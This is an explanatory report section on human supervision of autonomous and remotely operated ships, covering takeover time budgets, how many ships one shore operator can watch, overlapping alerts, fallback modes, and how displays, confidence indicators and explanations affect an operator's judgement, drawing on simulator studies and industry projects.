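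To be 95% confident that software fails in fewer than one encounter in 10,000, a company needs about 30,000 representative encounters without a failure. A ship with ten encounters in each four-hour watch would need 500 days. In the open ocean, with perhaps three encounters a day, one ship would need more than 27 years. Simulations and a larger fleet can shorten the time, but only if they include the unusual cases that the software is likely to get wrong.

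### An ore carrier with an empty bridge

MarineLink's *ABS and Partners to Develop Conditional Unmanned Bridge* (2026) reports that four companies announced an agreement in June to study removing the officer from the bridge for part of a voyage. The ship is one of Polaris Shipping's very large ore carriers, which can carry about 325,000 tonnes. Its bridge would be empty only on deep-sea passages under defined low-risk conditions.

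Polaris will use data from its ships to work out what the boundary between human and automated operation should be. Avikus, a navigation-software company owned by the shipbuilding group HD Hyundai, will specify how the autonomous system should work. HD Hyundai Heavy Industries will identify changes to the ship's design, and ABS will review the concept for safety and compare it with current rules. The agreement covers a concept study, so it does not yet allow the crew to leave the bridge.

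One aim of the unmanned bridge is to save labour, according to The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation*. Avikus expects it to be the first form of autonomous shipping to reach the market under the MASS Code. IMO plans a mandatory version of the code for 2030.

Under this plan the software runs the ship alone for hours and then hands control back to a person. People are poor at watching an empty sea, so an officer supervising the software there may catch few of its errors, and could instead sleep or do useful work. Open ocean also gives the software fewer ships to deal with and more room to turn.

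When the bridge is empty, nobody will notice a failure the software does not detect. If the software loses the echo of an approaching ship and sounds no alarm, an officer in a cabin won't see the ship's lights, as one on the bridge might. Small yachts can be hard to see on radar, and some do not broadcast their position. A rule that allows an empty bridge "when traffic is light" is therefore risky if the software alone decides that traffic is light. The ship needs a separate check, such as a second set of sensors that can call the officer even when the main system reports no problem.

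The ship also has to call the officer before the bridge becomes too risky to leave empty. If fog is the risk, it should call while visibility is still falling. Polaris sensibly plans to account for crew response times, but times recorded from officers already on the bridge would be far too short for one who has to wake up, dress and climb several decks.

### What the returning officer needs to know

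On an ordinary ship, the officer going off watch tells the next one about the traffic and anything unusual. An officer called back to an empty bridge can get that information only from the ship's systems, possibly while the encounter that prompted the call is still under way.

The officer first needs to know why the ship's system alerted them. Fog, a failed radar and a vessel that the software can't identify require different responses. The message should separate what the system has measured from what it has inferred, because people tend to keep believing the first explanation they hear, as happened on *Manawanui*.

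Next, the officer needs to know what is steering the ship and what it will do if the officer doesn't intervene. The software may already have started a turn to starboard. An officer who doesn't know this could order a second turn, or cancel a manoeuvre that the other ship is relying on. The officer also needs to know which control turns off automatic steering, and to see confirmation that it is off.

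The officer also needs to know the position and movement of each ship that matters, its closest point of approach, and which ship has to give way. The officer needs their recent history as well, because the positions on the screen do not show that another ship called by radio four minutes ago and got no answer, or that it has altered course twice.

The officer also needs to know how far to trust this information. If the call came because two sensors disagree, a chart based on only one of them could be as misleading as the one on *Royal Majesty*. The handover should therefore include the source of the ship's position, when an independent source last confirmed it, and which sensors are not working.

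A screen can't provide everything the officer needs. After leaving a lit cabin, the officer can take twenty minutes or more to adapt fully to the dark, and until then may miss a faint light that someone on watch would have seen. A loaded ore carrier also responds slowly to the helm, and an officer who has not handled it for days may misjudge how early to turn. A cautious design would have the ship call the officer well before any decision is due, and slow down in the meantime if the traffic astern allows.

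## How much time an operator needs and how many ships one can watch

An officer returning to an empty bridge has to catch up on one ship, while an operator ashore may have six. Any of the six can need help while the operator is busy with another. Fjortoft and Rodseth (2020) write in *Using the operational envelope to make autonomous ships safer* that the system must give people enough time to understand the situation and act correctly. A designer can draw up a time budget to find out how much time is enough.

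### A time budget for one ship

A time budget compares the time available with the time a takeover needs. In the head-on meeting, the ships close at 0.4 nautical miles a minute. Suppose the alarm comes at six miles and the supervised ship has to start turning by two miles. The time available is

(6 − 2) / 0.4 = 10 minutes.

The takeover might use that time as follows:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Noticing the alarm and turning to the right ship | 20 seconds |
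| Working out the traffic and what the software is doing | 3 minutes |
| Choosing a manoeuvre | 1 minute 30 seconds |
| Entering and checking the command | 30 seconds |
| Sending it and receiving confirmation | 10 seconds |
| Waiting for the ship to start turning | 30 seconds |
| Total | 6 minutes |

These times are illustrative, although the three minutes are close to what captains report. The link delay hardly matters here, but a delay of a few seconds is much more troublesome when someone is steering by hand in a harbour.

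The ship's slow response also affects where the two-mile limit should be. If the turn takes effect a minute late, the ships will be 1.6 miles apart, and the ship will have to turn 44 degrees instead of 35 to pass at 0.6 miles. A designer should therefore base the limit on trials of the actual ship, including trials with it fully loaded.

### How long captains take

Captains already do something similar to a takeover. When the officer on watch runs into trouble and calls the captain, the captain may be asleep or doing paperwork and has to find out what is happening before taking charge. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues treated such calls as takeovers from an autonomous ship and asked 47 people with a captain's licence about them in an online questionnaire.

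The captains said they needed an average of 2.9 minutes in an emergency, and 6.1 minutes in routine circumstances, to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. Some reported needing up to 10 minutes for emergencies and 30 for routine calls. Captains with more experience did not report shorter times.

Many also described two particular calls:

| Call | Average time to take over | Average time available |
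|---|---|---|
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

In the most stressful calls, this left an average of five minutes to choose a manoeuvre and carry it out. But a design based on the average would give many slower operators too little time. In the head-on meeting, a captain who needed ten minutes to understand the emergency would have had no time left to choose a turn.

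The captains reported these times from memory, and people are poor at estimating minutes under stress. Captains who arrived too late may also have been less willing to say so. Wróbel and colleagues say their sample is too small to represent the world's captains.

An operator ashore would not have to walk to the bridge but would miss the officer's handover. In the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains found the officer's handover effective, while only 18 found the bridge's alarms and messages effective.

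Other estimates are much shorter. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites early tests on highly automated inland vessels that suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds, even in simplified scenarios. *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships* (Porathe, 2023) offers a way to reconcile the figures. An operator who has been following an encounter may be ready in seconds, but one busy with another vessel will more likely need minutes.

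### When two ships call at once

Suppose that two of the operator's ships send alerts at the same moment, each with another vessel approaching head-on from six miles away. The operator takes six minutes to deal with the first ship, which starts turning when the oncoming vessel is 3.6 miles away. A turn of 19 degrees is then enough to pass it at a distance of 0.6 miles.

The second ship doesn't start turning until minute 12, two minutes too late. By then the distance is down to 1.2 miles, and it takes a 60-degree turn to get the same passing distance.

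If each case takes S minutes and each ship can wait T minutes, the operator can handle both only if the second call comes at least

2S − T

minutes after the first. Here that is two minutes. Cutting each case to five minutes would solve the problem, and so would sounding the alarm at 6.8 miles, which gives the operator 12 minutes. However, an earlier alarm will also go off in more encounters that would have resolved themselves, and this means more calls and more overlaps.

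Six minutes is also a rather optimistic figure for two ships. It is only enough if the operator leaves the first ship as soon as it begins to turn, without checking that the other vessel responds sensibly. The operator also has to work out which ship is more urgent before starting on either.

### What the operator loses ashore

An officer on a bridge notices a lot without trying. The deck heels in a turn, the engine sounds different under load, and the officer may see another ship's bow swing before the radar shows a new course. Mariners call their feel for how a ship is behaving "ship sense".

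Cameras and microphones can replace some of this for an operator ashore, but the operator may still order a sharp turn without realising how badly the ship is already rolling. Ole Andreas Alsos, who studies remote centres at the Norwegian university NTNU, argues in Ocean Autonomy Cluster's *Situation awareness by design* that remote operation has to give operators a sense of presence as well as information.

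In *Final Report Shore Control Centre*, MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf (2015) describe a test in which experienced navigators tried to steer a simulated ship remotely, using software that predicted its movements. The system failed the test, and the researchers mainly blamed the navigators' unfamiliarity with how the ship handled and the software's limited functions. An operator responsible for six different ships would have to learn how each one handles.

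Ship-handling skills also fade without use, and Porathe doubts that operators who lost theirs long ago could control a ship entirely by hand. He suggests that they instead enter a heading and speed or drag the planned route on a chart, with a joystick for emergencies.

That would work well in the head-on meeting, where the operator needs only a new heading, but less well after a steering fault, when the ship may not follow it. Operators therefore still need to practice steering by hand regularly in a simulator, preferably one that reproduces their own ships and the delay on the link.

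### Where six ships per operator came from

MUNIN, an EU research project on uncrewed cargo ships that ran from 2012 to 2015, planned for one operator to watch six ships. Each ship had a dashboard with nine panels. A green flag on a panel meant all was well, yellow meant the operator should check something, and red meant a critical problem.

The project tested this plan in two rounds of simulator trials, but only one ship at a time had a problem, such as an engine fault or another vessel that failed to give way. The trials could show whether the dashboard was usable, but not whether an operator with six ships could cope when two needed help at once.

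Researchers added a third round in May 2015 to test this. One or two ships raised alerts while the operator also dealt with distractions such as radio calls. MacKinnon and colleagues thought the participants generally did well, but recorded the result as "Inconclusive due to limited data analysis". They warned that more complex events might overload an operator.

They recorded the other shore-centre results as "not declined", which means only that the tests did not refute the claims. They do not say how many people took part, and no group watched fewer ships for comparison. One claim was that an operator would have enough time for a sudden takeover when another ship was four miles away. In the head-on meeting, with the same two-mile limit, the operator would have only five minutes to do a job that takes six.

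*Enhancing operator situational awareness through enhanced design of Shore Control Centre interface* (Arholm, 2019) criticised the project for not explaining how it chose six ships per operator or its monitoring routine. Under that routine, an operator would actively monitor each ship in turn for five minutes, then passively watch all six for thirty. Each ship would therefore get close attention for five minutes in an hour, and the whole 15-minute head-on meeting could happen between two of these checks.

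### Experiments with one, three and six ships

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) describes the most useful experiment so far. The 32 participants, some of them navigators and some video gamers, each intervened twice in a simulator. The automation detected the first critical event and handed over control, but participants had to notice the second event themselves.

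Participants performed worse when they supervised three vessels instead of one, when they had 20 seconds to act instead of 60, and when they had no decision support. Monitoring passively for 30 minutes instead of five affected their boredom but made only a minor difference to their performance. Neither the gamers nor the navigators did better overall.

The last two findings are easy to over-interpret. If half the participants were in each condition, each comparison was between two groups of 16, which is only enough to reliably detect a difference of about one standard deviation. The study could have missed smaller benefits of sea experience. Half an hour is also short compared with a four-hour watch, and a 60-second emergency gives a navigator little chance to use their knowledge of how other ships behave.

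Several of the same researchers examined takeovers on a simulated version of *milliAmpere2*, an autonomous research ferry, in *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024). They found that the time available affected performance most, followed by task complexity and whether the operator had a warning. Boredom mattered only in combination with the time available, and experience made no significant difference. The factors are so similar that the two papers may share data, so they should not count as two independent results.

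Kaarstad, Braseth and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Workload when Novices and Experts Supervise Autonomous Ships*, also found that workload was higher with three ships than with one. A higher workload isn't always bad for an operator who would otherwise be bored, so the finding doesn't show that three ships are too many.

For a master's thesis, Arholm tested the supervision of up to six ships in a simulator at a Dutch research institute. The 13 participants ranged from maritime students to working mariners. Each completed four half-hour sessions, three of which included an incident such as a rudder failure. The system had no audible alarms.

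| Ships watched | People | Workload score | Average reaction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.80 | 37 seconds |
| 3 | 4 | 2.58 | 25 seconds |
| 6 | 5 | 2.66 | 52 seconds |

People who watched more ships reported a higher workload and felt less aware of the situation. The differences in reaction time and passing distance could easily be due to chance, but each group had only four or five people, so the study could have detected only a very large effect.

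In one incident, the average passing distances were roughly 200 metres with one ship, 55 with three and 40 with six. All of these would be alarmingly close, which suggests that the display and the missing alarms were a problem even for people watching one ship. Participants who felt more aware didn't pass at measurably safer distances. This is another reason to be cautious about the six-ship plan, since its tests relied heavily on questionnaires and interviews.

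Newer work uses more realistic ships but doesn't establish how many one operator can watch. *Study on Competency Requirements for Remote Operators of MASS* (Murai, 2026), a slide deck from June, describes an experiment in which apparently only one captain watched replays of four vessels. Where the captain looked depended on how congested the water was, and the captain's mental workload stayed stable. But nobody can take over a ship in a replay, so the experiment didn't test how the captain would handle two requests to take over at once.

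The Norwegian trial with a chief engineer ashore uses real ships. Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone* reports approval for one vessel in July 2025, approval for two per operator in October, and a trial with three from February 2026. The technician on the first three-ship shift said that talking with the crews aboard made it work, but an operator navigating three uncrewed ships would have no one aboard to talk to.

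As of late 2025, Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels under realistic conditions. In May 2026, the EU project SEAMLESS, which develops automated short-distance cargo shipping, ran a demonstration in the Oslofjord. Project partner SINTEF says the demonstration showed that several vessels can be managed as one fleet. A demonstration can show that the equipment works, but measuring how often an operator misses something takes many more hours.

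### How often calls overlap

Without good experiments, a designer can at least calculate how often two ships will need help at once. Suppose that each ship needs an operator's help 2% of the time and that the ships' problems are unrelated. While the operator is helping one of six ships, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs help is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%.

The table shows how this changes with the number of ships. The last column assumes that the ships sail all year.

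| Ships per operator | Chance that another ship needs help during a call | Time with two or more ships needing help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 4 hours a year |
| 3 | 4.0% | 10 hours a year |
| 6 | 9.6% | 50 hours a year |

Doubling the fleet from three ships to six makes overlapping calls almost five times as common, because the number of pairs of ships that can call at the same time rises from 3 to 15.

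Not every overlap makes a ship wait too long. At six minutes a call, six ships would produce nearly ten calls in an eight-hour shift. If every call were like the head-on meeting, the second ship would wait too long only if it called within two minutes of the first. That would happen after about one call in 30, or once every three shifts, which is far too often for something that could end in a collision.

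Better software would make calls rarer, but the operator would get less practice. If each ship needed help only 0.1% of the time, an operator with six ships would take one call every two shifts.

The 9.6% estimate is also too low for a real fleet, because ships share weather and software. Suppose each ship needs help 1% of the time in normal conditions and 21% of the time in fog, and fog covers the whole fleet 5% of the time. Each ship still needs help 2% of the time on average, but more than half of the demand comes in fog, and the chance that another ship needs help during a call rises from 9.6% to about 39%.

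A software fault can be worse than fog. If an update installed on all six ships makes them mistake a certain kind of buoy for a vessel, several may alert the operator within minutes of each other as they enter similar waters. The operator will get no alerts if the update makes the ships miss small boats. A failure at the remote centre can cut off every ship at the same time.

These figures also leave out silent failures. While an operator spends six minutes on one ship, nobody is checking the other five for a lost echo.

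### Fewer ships, a second team or a ship that can wait

The simplest response is to give each operator fewer ships. Porathe proposes varying the number during a shift, with up to six ships on the open ocean, fewer in complicated waters and probably one for mooring. Each assignment would have an "operator readiness level" specifying how long the operator may take to respond, so the software could call earlier when the operator has more ships.

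This is a sensible use of the time budget, but it depends on predicting busy periods, and an encounter with a fishing fleet, unlike a port approach, may not be on the schedule. Having fewer ships per operator also raises wages per ship.

SEAMLESS keeps the larger fleet and adds a second remote crew. In normal operation, the first crew's screens show only the most important information about each ship. When a ship has a problem, they show it in detail. If several ships have problems at once, the second crew takes over responsibility for some of them, according to SINTEF.

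The second team also needs time to understand the situation. If it needs six minutes and the ship can wait ten, the first operator has at most four minutes to recognise the overload and hand the ship over. The transfer should probably be automatic, because an overloaded operator may be the last to notice the overload. Both teams need to know exactly when responsibility changes, or each may think the other is steering.

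A relief team works best when ships have unrelated problems. MUNIN assumed five operators for 30 ships, plus one relief operator with a workstation for six ships. If each ship independently needs help 2% of the time, two or more operators will be overloaded at once for about three hours a year, so one relief operator is nearly always enough. If all 30 ships are in the fog described above, two or more operators will be overloaded at once about 60% of the time. The relief team should therefore cover ships in a different sea area, and ideally ships with different software.

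A third possibility is a ship that can make itself safe while it waits for the operator. If the supervised ship slows from 12 knots to 6 as soon as it calls the operator, the two ships close at 0.3 miles a minute instead of 0.4. The operator then has over 13 minutes, just enough for two six-minute cases. The gain would be smaller in practice because a real ship takes time to slow down. Slowing down is reasonable in a head-on meeting if there is room astern, but a stand-on ship is supposed to keep its course and speed.

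Christensen and colleagues tested a more flexible fallback for small vessels. Their software draws several short routes over the water in a camera image. An AI model that interprets images and text picks the most cautious route or has the vessel hold its position. The operator can override this choice immediately with a joystick, in keeping with the draft MASS Code.

In 40 harbour scenes, models that responded in under ten seconds were almost as good at interpreting the situation as slower ones. The system also kept further from fires than simple rules based only on geometry did. A single run on the water then covered the whole sequence, from alert to operator takeover.

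This could help with hazards that ordinary collision-avoidance software doesn't recognize, such as divers whose presence is marked by a flag. But the tests used one vessel at a time, so they don't show that the fallback lets an operator handle more vessels. A large cargo ship also can't hold its position the way a small harbour craft with thrusters can.

Every remotely supervised ship needs a fallback, however many ships the operator watches, because the operator can't help a ship after the link fails. The Dutch maritime research institute MARIN advised that a competent operator must stay in the wheelhouse of an inland vessel unless the vessel has a reliable fallback, such as an autonomous mode that can hold a safe position or track.

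A fallback that protects one part of a ship can endanger the rest. In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky* was off the Norwegian coast in a storm with 1,373 people on board. Its diesel generators were low on lubricating oil, and as the ship rolled, automatic protection shut them down. The ship lost all propulsion and drifted to within about a ship's length of grounding before the crew restarted the engines. Porathe argues that the crew should have been able to postpone the shutdown, since sheltered water was only half an hour away. An autonomous ship programmed to stop in uncertain situations could run the same risk near a rocky shore, with nobody on board to restart the engines.

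## What the display should tell the operator

In the six-minute takeover, the operator spends three minutes working out what the traffic and the software are doing. If a better display cut that to one minute, an operator with two ships calling at once could deal with both in eight minutes, within the ten that each can wait. A display that showed only the software's answer would be the quickest to read, but it could lead the operator to a wrong decision.

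### One encounter, three messages

Suppose the red ship is again six miles ahead. The low sun has blotted out the picture from the starboard camera, which covers the water where the small fishing boat is. The screen could show any of these messages:

- Status: "Motor vessel 6.0 miles ahead on opposite course. Head-on. Passing distance 0.0 miles in 15 minutes. No starboard camera picture."
- Command: "Turn 12° to starboard."
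- Command with reasons and confidence: "Turn 12° to starboard. Head-on meeting (97% certain). Turn raises passing distance from 0.0 to 0.6 miles. Water to starboard clear (70% certain, no camera picture)."

With fifteen minutes to act, the status message is the best of these messages for an officer who is steering the ship. The officer still has to choose the turn, so they have a reason to check the water the ship would turn into. In the icing study, Sarter and Schroeder found that wrong information did less harm when presented as a status than as a command. Daronnat (2022), in *Comparing levels and types of situational awareness*, similarly reported that, for people working with a software agent, descriptive explanations had a more positive effect than prescriptive ones.

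A status message can still bias the officer towards one action, because the word "head-on" nearly determines which way to turn. The message should therefore include the measurements used to choose the label, such as the other ship's course, so that the officer can check the label.

The longest message suits a supervisor whose software has already chosen a turn, because the supervisor has to judge that plan and "Turn 12° to starboard" gives no basis for doing so. The 70% is probably the most useful part, because the supervisor can use it to decide where to look.

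### When seconds count

A plain command is better than a status message when the command is right more often than the operator could work out a safe action in time. Suppose officers with a status message find a safe turn 98% of the time if they have ten minutes, but only 60% of the time if they have one. If they instead always followed a command that was right 90% of the time, they would turn safely less often when they had ten minutes, but more often when they had one.

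Airliners already use plain commands this way. When two aircraft are within about half a minute of colliding, their collision-avoidance systems order the crews to climb or descend, and coordinate so that they don't tell both crews to climb. Ships have no equivalent coordination, so a command to turn to port that would otherwise be right could be disastrous if the other ship's officer turns to starboard.

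Remote operators would also have trouble following instructions in time. Porathe (2021), in *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, argues that nobody should ask them to make split-second decisions. In his concept, the display supports decisions one to ten minutes ahead, and the software takes full responsibility for any decision needed sooner.

Plain commands still have a smaller role, for urgent actions that only a person can take and that do little harm if the diagnosis is wrong. On *Manawanui*, "Switch to manual steering" would have been a good command when the officer reported the loss of steering, even if a thruster had really failed.

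### Showing how sure the software is

John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter tested a confidence display in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (2006). Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to help them detect and handle icing. Fifteen knew only how reliable the aid was overall. The other 15 saw the aid's current confidence level and how it had changed over time.

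The pilots who saw the updated confidence had significantly fewer stalls. They also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely and were more likely to reverse their first response when that response wasn't working. Reversing is vital in icing because the recoveries from a wing stall and a tailplane stall are nearly opposite. But all 30 pilots had the aid, so the experiment can't show whether an aid with a confidence display is better than no aid.

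Reversing a turn late can itself be dangerous, because the other ship's officer may have seen the first turn and be relying on it. The supervisor therefore needs to see any doubt about a turn before the ship starts it.

A confidence display can also backfire if the software is confidently wrong. Suppose the software makes 50 errors in 1,000 encounters, and a supervisor who has no confidence display catches 40% of them, or 20. With the display, the supervisor checks the uncertain cases closely and catches 80% of the errors among them, but relaxes over the confident ones and catches only 10%. (All these rates are invented.)

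| Errors marked as uncertain | Errors marked as confident | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 18 | 27 |
| 10 | 40 | 12 |

The display helps in the first row and does harm in the second. If u is the share of errors caught among uncertain cases, c the share caught among confident cases and b the share caught without the display, the software has to mark at least

(b − c) / (u − c) = (0.4 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1) ≈ 43%

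of its errors as uncertain for the display to break even. A designer can count from test records how many errors the software marked as uncertain, but needs an experiment with supervisors to find the other three numbers.

Even in the first row, the supervisor misses about 16 of the 18 confident errors with the display, compared with about 11 without it. A company that installs a confidence display should expect its supervisors to miss fewer errors overall, but more of the confident ones.

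The software can't warn the operator of some errors. If it hasn't detected a fishing boat, for example, it can't show a certainty percentage for it. One of Porathe's screen designs marks the software's chosen turn with "some kind of certainty index", in this case 98. An officer could read that as a 98% chance that the turn is safe, when it might only measure the software's confidence about which rule applies. A useful display would specify what the number measures. It would also show which parts of the sea the sensors cover poorly, since the software can report a blocked camera even when it can't report the boat.

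### Three layers, starting with the decision

The screen with the red and orange ships comes from a design in which van de Merwe and colleagues sorted the available information into three layers. A supervisor can start with the first layer and add the others.

| Layer | What it shows in the head-on meeting |
|---|---|
| Decision | The planned track for 18 minutes, the letters GW, and current and next actions, including speed |
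| Analysis | The red ship as the highest risk, the orange ship as relevant to the turn, the type of encounter, where the supervised ship has room to manoeuvre, and the factors behind its safe speed |
| Sensor inputs | Every target the system has detected, its initial classification, and the state of the sensors |

The display presents information in the reverse order of the software's processing, which begins with the sensors and ends with the turn. Van de Merwe and colleagues reasoned that supervisors first want to know whether the system can avoid the collision, and only then need to examine how it reached its plan. They also wanted to avoid showing everything at once, which would probably overload the supervisor.

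This order is sensible for someone watching several ships, but it puts some of the best evidence of an error last. If the software has missed the fishing boat, the decision layer shows a tidy turn and the analysis layer highlights the red and orange ships. The sensor layer draws a green circle around every detected target, so an officer who has seen the boat can notice that it has no circle.

Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024), in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, had 34 navigators interpret what a collision-avoidance system was showing them in 16 traffic situations, at two levels of complexity and four levels of transparency. The transparency levels differed in how much of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs the display showed.

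More transparency improved the navigators' situation awareness without increasing their mental workload. But they took longer to understand the system's decisions and planned actions when the display also showed its reasoning. Complex traffic lowered awareness, raised workload and slowed comprehension, and transparency mostly did not prevent this. With more transparency, however, the navigators maintained their understanding of the system's reasoning even in complex traffic.

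The lack of any effect on workload is encouraging and agrees with earlier research. Van de Merwe's 2023 presentation, *Teaming with automation in future maritime systems*, summarised a review of studies from several fields that also found promising effects on performance without added workload. The review covered 17 articles, according to van de Merwe's 2024 doctoral thesis.

The gain in awareness is harder to interpret. A navigator who can read the software's reasoning on the screen will understand that reasoning better, but catching a bad turn also requires noticing that the reasoning is wrong, which is a different skill. Van de Merwe and colleagues advise care in applying the results where time is critical. Their navigators only had to interpret the screen, while an operator ashore may have to act on it before the ships come within two miles of each other.

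Results from two other projects are less favourable. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) tested a set of display layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators, pausing the scenarios to ask participants what they knew. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next. But the layers did not improve awareness at every level, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making, which the display may have encouraged.

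*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* reports three experiments on plant automation. Transparency helped in the two experiments where automation controlled individual components, but not measurably in the other, where automation took over whole procedures and had its own displays. Collision-avoidance software resembles the automation that took over whole procedures, because it assesses the traffic and chooses and carries out a turn.

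### A screen for an operator who has lost track

Exploring a layered display takes time that an operator who has just spent an hour on another ship does not have. Porathe designed the "Quickly Getting into the Loop Display" for that moment. It opens automatically when the software sends a help request. The layout is always the same, so that operators can learn where to look.

In Porathe's example, the supervised ship is the stand-on ship, and a vessel approaching from port should give way but shows no sign of doing so. An icon at the top left shows the other vessel's type and size and the angle from which someone on the bridge would see it. Next to it, a clock counts down to when the software will act. An eye symbol shows the visibility and has a special form for restricted visibility, when no ship is the stand-on ship. Wind and current appear there too.

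Below these, the text covers the problem, the rule that applies, and what the software is about to do. The operator can order that action immediately with one button. The screen also shows a map or camera picture, with a border that is yellow for information, orange for a warning and red for an alarm.

This would answer most of the questions an officer has when returning to an empty bridge. The countdown is especially useful because it makes clear what happens if the operator does nothing. The software always acts when the countdown ends, so a slow operator or a broken link doesn't leave the ship without a plan.

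In the example, however, the clock shows 36 seconds. Captains report needing about three minutes to understand an emergency, so an operator who first looks at the screen at that point can do little more than let the software go ahead. The clock would have to start several minutes earlier for the operator's approval to mean much. If that is impossible, it would be more honest to attribute the action to the software and not record the operator as having supervised it.

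The other weakness is that the software may misdiagnose the problem. Because it selects the information for the screen, the operator would then lose time on irrelevant details, as Porathe acknowledges. On *Manawanui*, a screen headed "thruster failure" would have reinforced the crew's mistaken diagnosis. A line showing which system was steering the ship would have helped whichever diagnosis the software made, and every such screen should include one.

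Porathe also suggests running a copy of the ship's decision software ashore. If the link failed, the copy would keep estimating what the ship was doing, so the operator could follow it through a short interruption. This could repeat the failure on *Royal Majesty*, whose console displayed estimated positions exactly like real ones. The estimates would need to look different from real data, with a clock showing the time since the last real data arrived.

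The operator also needs a way to step in. Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight*, point out that oversight requires enough knowledge to understand a system and the power to change what it does. Porathe's ferry control panel supports both well. It draws the software's chosen turn as a solid green line, other turns that comply with the collision regulations as dashed green lines, and turns that break them in yellow or red. The operator can click a line to choose that turn, or take over with the joystick.

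These designs are at an early stage. Porathe developed the 2021 concepts at a desk during the pandemic, without interviewing users, and presented the 2022 screen as a first prototype for later testing. Nobody yet knows how much of the three minutes the screen would save.

### Why this turn and not another

People who ask for an explanation usually want to know why one thing happened instead of another. An officer looking at the 12-degree turn might wonder why the software didn't slow down or turn further. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (Jose, Madsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a display that answers such questions.

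Their software gives every possible manoeuvre a set of costs, such as collision risk, breaking the rules and straying from the planned course, and picks the manoeuvre with the lowest total. To explain its choice, it compares the chosen manoeuvre with an alternative, finds the cost on which the chosen one does better by the largest amount, and turns that into a short sentence. Here is how this might work in the head-on meeting, with invented costs:

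| Manoeuvre | Collision risk | Breaking the rules | Leaving the course | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12° to starboard | 6 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Hold course | 60 | 10 | 0 | 70 |
| 12° to port | 6 | 30 | 3 | 39 |
| 30° to starboard | 2 | 0 | 8 | 10 |

The largest reduction from turning to starboard instead of holding course is in collision risk (54 points), so the display would explain that the turn raises the passing distance from 0.0 to 0.6 miles. To explain why the ship should turn to starboard rather than port, the display would state that the head-on rule requires it.

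In the last row, the software ranks a 12-degree turn above a 30-degree turn because the smaller turn stays closer to the course. The display would give that reason but omit that the larger turn has a third of the collision risk and would pass the other ship at about 1.6 miles. By design, the explanation contains only the strongest point in favour of the software's choice. An officer deciding whether to accept a turn also needs the strongest point against it, which the software has already calculated.

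Four experienced officers tried the display on videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. They generally found the explanations useful for understanding the system and liked having an alternative to compare. They were less sure that the display gave them enough information to accept or reject a manoeuvre. Their ratings also suggested that the explanations made it more work to react quickly.

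The benefit of explanations seemed to depend on the traffic. One officer paid little attention to them in the first encounter, with a single ship, because the planned track was clear enough. Another thought explanations could shorten reaction times when several ships were involved. Jose and colleagues suggest providing explanations on demand. Three of the four officers wanted to choose the alternative themselves.

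With two ships approaching head-on, three of the four officers rejected the software's plan. They wanted to call the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the rules. The software could not compare its plan with that option because it evaluated only changes of course and speed. An explanation can cover only the alternatives a designer has thought of, and an experienced officer may know a better one.

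A study of four officers watching videos can help a designer improve a display, but it can't show whether the display leads to better decisions. Jose and colleagues did not measure performance, and they warn that the officers may have liked the display only because it was new.

### Trust and good judgement

Much of the research on ships measures how much navigators say they trust a system. Better explanations may raise that trust, but high trust is useful only when the system deserves it.

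Song, Papadimitriou and colleagues (*Experimental trust dynamics modelling in supervised autonomous ship navigation in collision avoidance scenarios*, 2025) tracked how much 26 people with varying sea experience trusted an autonomous ship as it dealt with a vessel approaching from starboard. Trust rose gradually during routine sailing, dropped sharply while the ship chose and carried out its manoeuvre, and partly recovered at the end. It was higher when the ship followed the collision regulations and turned at an appropriate time.

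The drop in trust is reassuring in one way, because people became more critical when the ship was doing something that could go wrong. But turning very early also reduced trust, even though an early turn usually leaves more room for error. Participants seem to have judged the ship partly by whether it behaved as they expected. A display that explained why the ship was turning early might prevent a needless takeover, but it might also discourage an operator from making a justified one.

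An earlier simulator study shows how generous such judgements can be. Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, told seven final-year deck officer students that they were looking after eight ships from shore. When they received a call from a ship, they went to its simulated bridge and found a proposed route on the chart, with no reasons given and at least 60 seconds before they had to act. In four of the eight scenarios, an experienced navigator had deliberately made the route worse, though not bad enough to cause a collision.

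The students still rated the system's accuracy at 60% and its reliability at 61% on average, on a scale from very bad to very good. These ratings are high for a system that gave poor advice half the time, although they don't mean the students thought 60% of the routes were right. They rated their comfort with relying on it for critical decisions lower, at 44%.

The students also misread one of the routes. Two ships were approaching from starboard, and the students thought the route turned to port and passed ahead of both. In fact, it passed behind the first ship and only then turned to port to give the second more room. A line on a chart shows where the ship will go but not where the other ships will be when it gets there. All seven students asked for a way to run the situation forward and see the outcome. Four wanted to know which rules the system was applying, and three wanted it to mark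 the ships it had taken into account.

The run-forward function is probably the best of these requests. It lets the officer check the plan's result without first accepting the reasoning behind it, and it also works for the officer's own plan. It would still leave out any ship the software had missed.

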